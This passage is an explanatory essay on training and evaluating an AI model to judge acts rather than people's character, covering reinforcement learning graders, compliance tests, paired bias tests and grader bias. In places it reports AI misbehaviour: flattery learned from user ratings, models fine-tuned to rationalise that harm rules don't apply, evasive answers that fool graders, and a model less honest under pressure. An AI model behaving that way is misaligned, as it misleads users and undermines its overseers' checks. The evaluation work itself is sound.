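Developers can also train a model on documents about a rule, such as an invented magazine article on how an assistant answers questions about people's partners. Kutasov and colleagues found that models recalled the constitution better when trained on documents about it than when trained on the same content as questions and answers.

### Reinforcement learning with a grader

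In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually another model that has the rule in front of it. Khursheed and colleagues used a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the girlfriend has described one hidden debt and asked "Is he a liar?", and the grader scores four answers out of 10:

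| Answer | Score | Difference from the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Hiding it was wrong, but one debt doesn't show that he's dishonest. Did you ever ask him about money?" | 9 | +4 |
| "Hiding it was wrong." | 6 | +1 |
| "Only you can know what he's like." | 3 | −2 |
| "Yes, he's a liar." | 2 | −3 |

Training makes answers with a positive difference more likely and the others less likely. If the grader gave the vague answer a 9, the model would learn to be vague, even if the developer had written a clear rule.

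Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to make Claude politically even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), training rewards answers that better match a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts instructions on even-handedness in Claude's system prompt, which it says can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. A system prompt is quicker to change than a model, so a developer could test drafts of the act-first rule there before training a model on one.

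Training on general traits may also help. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and fairness. A model wrote conversations that tested each trait in areas such as health, law and business, and wrote grading criteria for each conversation. These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning data, but the average score for the traits rose from 0.41 to 0.61, compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including one of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, and significantly worse on three. Training a model to be fair about boyfriends might therefore make it fairer about bosses and senators, but this would need checking because the other tests mostly concerned deception, cheating,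 safety and health.

### How training could go wrong

A model may learn to be evasive, because a vague answer never makes an unsupported claim about anyone's character. Graders can miss this. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that called an issue complex but never dealt with the request. A grader that did the same here would reward "relationships are complicated". The grading criteria should therefore require the model to judge the act and explain what information is missing.

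The model may also soften its judgement of the act. Harsh words about an act and about a person often appear together in writing, so training a model to avoid condemning people may also discourage it from condemning what they did. A model that says "He may have wanted to protect you" avoids calling the boyfriend dishonest by making the concealment sound kind. Training should include cases in which the act is serious but little else is known about the person, such as a man who once emptied a joint account. A good answer would condemn what he did without drawing a conclusion about his character.

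A third risk is that the model replaces "liar" with a phrase that means the same, such as "you can't believe a word he says" or "that's just who he is". A grader that only looked for forbidden words would pass both phrases and wrongly fail "that was a dishonest thing to say", which judges an act. The grader has to check whether the answer makes a claim about how the man behaves in general.

If the evidence falls short in 90% of the training conversations, a model that always answers "that doesn't settle what he's like" will be right 90% of the time without weighing the evidence. The girlfriend would then get the same answer about six years of lies as about one hidden debt. Including about as many conversations with strong evidence as with weak evidence would remove that shortcut.

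Later training can undo earlier training. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discourages flattery. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a reward could also train an assistant to endorse users' judgements of other people, since a user who is angry with her boyfriend might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees he is a liar.

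Khursheed and colleagues tested how well earlier training on rules against causing harm holds up under later training. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, then measured how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests of that kind. The rate for the original gpt-oss-20b rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models already trained on the rules reached 60% by then, and had almost caught up with the original after 120 steps. In 92% of these models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". A model could similarly reason that "manipulator" describes a pattern of behaviour and not a trait. The experiment rewarded rule-breaking on purpose, so ordinary training should do less damage, but the result is a good reason to repeat the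 tests after every later stage of training.

### What compliance tests can detect

The simplest check is to compare answers with one rule at a time. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) used 596 prompts covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. An answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

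| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

To check the notes, people labelled invented answers as compliant or not, and researchers looked into every case where the grader disagreed with them. But the test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A model that broke the act-first rule in 20% of conversations would still have a 51% chance of passing three prompts (0.8³). Guo and Wolfe accept that the test gives only a low-resolution view, and most of its prompts are simple requests that don't try to trick the model.

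SpecEval has 20 prompts for each of 118 rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model that broke a rule 20% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models and had models judge whether each answer complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64% of the time. These figures don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers. The companies' rules also differ, and some are easier to follow than others.

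An apparent violation may also be the fault of an unclear rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models grade answers against the Model Spec. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, or about 72% on average. Some of that agreement is luck. The graders flagged about 40% of the answers on average, so two graders who flagged 40% at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

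(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. For example, one grader passed a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution, because everything in it was true, while another failed it because of the omission. Graders could disagree in the same way about a list of the boyfriend's lies that left out the times he was honest. A developer could give the act-first rule to several graders, read the cases that divide them, and rewrite the rule before training anything.

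Anthropic also scores new models on how well they follow Claude's constitution, and reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did particularly well. But a score for the whole document can't show how well a model follows one particular rule. A model could also follow a rule and still treat people unequally. If a politician's record is close to the threshold, "yes, she's dishonest" and "that doesn't settle it" might both comply, and a model could give the harsher answer mostly about politicians from one party.

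### What paired tests can detect

Anthropic's test for political even-handedness checks for this kind of difference. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for Republican healthcare policy and one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy. A grader compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the model refused. In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

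Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have affected the ranking. It also published no comparison with a Claude model that hadn't been trained to be even-handed, so the scores don't show how much the training helped. The test covers single requests about American politics, mostly about policies rather than people. It measures whether the treatment is equal, not whether it is right, so a model that called every politician corrupt could score very well.

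*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests how models respond to questions with more or less loaded wording. It uses about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral when the wording was mild and showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. Strongly worded liberal questions affected them most. The same method would work for private quarrels, with versions running from "my boyfriend hid a debt" to "my snake of a boyfriend hid a debt".

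OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so we can learn little from this figure about the answers that do. A useful estimate here would have to cover only conversations in which users ask about someone's character.

### Designing a test for this rule

A test for the act-first default could borrow from all of these. It should use invented people, so the model can't rely on what it has read about them. Its stories should differ from those used in training, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations resembling a test improved the result on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate audit.

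The tester would first record how often the model ascribes a trait, and whether it does so more as the evidence grows. An overall rate isn't enough, as these invented results show:

| Record, with the user asking for a verdict | Model A ascribes a trait | Model B ascribes a trait |
|---|---|---|
| One lie | 2% | 24% |
| One lie and two more to cover it up | 6% | 25% |
| Separate lies to a partner about money | 12% | 25% |
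| Separate lies to a partner, an employer and a sister over six years | 80% | 26% |

Both models ascribe a trait in 25% of answers overall, but only Model A's answers depend on the evidence. Running the same stories without asking for a verdict would show whether a model still makes judgements.

Evaluators should also use the same answers to check whether the model still calls wrong acts wrong. Suppose that before training it condemned a serious act in 90% of answers and ascribed a trait without enough evidence in 40%, and that after training the figures were 60% and 5%. Evaluators who scored only the traits would consider the training a great success and miss the drop in condemnation of the act.

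To catch other ways of calling a man a liar, the tester could show people the model's answer without the question and ask how honest they think he is in general. A true list of his lies, which the rule allows, will also lower their opinion, so the tester should give another group only the facts and ask the same question. If the answer leaves readers with a much worse opinion than the facts do, the model has probably judged his character in other words.

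Praise and blame should need equally strong evidence, though not necessarily the same number of acts. In the earlier example of concealment and disclosure, it took four honest acts to outweigh one dishonest one. The tester could ask a panel to match flattering and unflattering records by how much they reveal about character, then check whether the model ascribes traits equally often for both kinds. A model that calls someone generous after one gift, but never calls anyone mean after one refusal, has a lower standard for praise.

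Answers should also stay consistent under rewording and pressure. The tester could ask "Is he a liar?", "Is he dishonest?" and "What kind of man does this?" about the same record, then have the user insist, demand one word or claim that another assistant said yes. The tester should repeat this for each new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert something false, if the falsehood seems fairly harmless. In other conversations, the user should reveal an important new fact, such as a forged bank statement, because otherwise a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

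### An example with two parties

Suppose the tester checks for equal treatment with 200 pairs of prompts about invented politicians, where the two prompts in each pair differ only in the politician's party. The model attributes a bad trait to the politician in 38 answers about Party A and 22 answers about Party B.

| | Trait ascribed to Party B's politician | No trait ascribed to Party B's politician | Total |
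|---|---|---|---|
| Trait ascribed to Party A's politician | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| No trait ascribed to Party A's politician | 8 | 154 | 162 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

In 168 pairs the model treated both politicians alike, so only the other 32 can show a bias. If party made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 16 would go each way. The actual split was 24 to 8. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is by dividing the squared difference by the total:

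(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

If party made no difference, a value of at least 8.0 would occur about 5 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.005). An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 7 in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

The size of the difference also matters. The model attributed a trait to 19% of Party A's politicians and 11% of Party B's, a difference of 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, runs from about 3 to 13 points.

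This calculation assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If the tester wrote 50 stories and ran each four times, one badly chosen story could affect four results. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) included three answers from each model to each scenario, and its confidence intervals became about 1.4 times as wide when it allowed for this repetition. The same widening here would give a range from just above 0 to nearly 16 points, which is much weaker evidence of bias.

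Testing many differences also produces false alarms. With six independent comparisons and the usual cut-off of p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Dividing the cut-off by six gives about 0.008, and the result for party still meets it. A small test that finds no difference doesn't prove fairness either. If 20 pairs had produced a split of 2 to 1, a large bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

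### Biased graders and unequal pairs

A biased grader could produce the same result from a fair model. Suppose the model ascribed a trait in 20 of the 200 answers about each party, and the grader found all of them. If the grader also wrongly found the trait in 10% of the other 180 answers about Party A, but only 1% of those about Party B, it would report 38 for Party A and about 22 for Party B, and the difference would look as statistically convincing as before.

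As a precaution, testers can remove names and parties from the answers before grading, although a mention of a policy may still reveal the party. People should also label a sample of answers from each party, so that the tester can compare the grader's mistakes for the two. Agreement between graders is weaker evidence of accuracy. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%. The models may have agreed more often because they were more careful than the people, or because they made the same mistakes.

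The choice of grader can also favour some models. Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh, and that both slightly preferred their own answers when applying their own developer's rules. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found that small graders tend to mark answers as compliant by default, sometimes just after describing a violation. Such a grader might miss most unsupported trait judgements.

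Pairs can also differ in ways the tester didn't intend. If the two politicians make the same remark about immigration, it may reveal more about the one whose party usually takes the opposite view. A false expenses claim works better because it means much the same in either party. Names can suggest age, class or ethnicity, so the tester should use several and swap them between parties. People from both parties could also check beforehand that the two records seem equally bad.

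Changing a person's sex raises a similar difficulty. A man who blocks the door during an argument may be more dangerous to his girlfriend than she would be to him, which could justify different safety advice but not calling the act wrong only when he does it. The user's relationship to the person matters too, because someone asking about themselves knows their own motives and history. A fairer comparison would be between a boyfriend and a brother or colleague, with each message stating how long the user has known him and how she found out about the lies.

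Some pairs should differ only in a detail that can't matter, such as one common surname instead of another within the same party. The verdicts will still differ in a few pairs because the model's answers vary from run to run, but neither surname should get consistently worse verdicts. If one does, the tester should look for a fault in the grading or the set-up before concluding that the model is politically biased.
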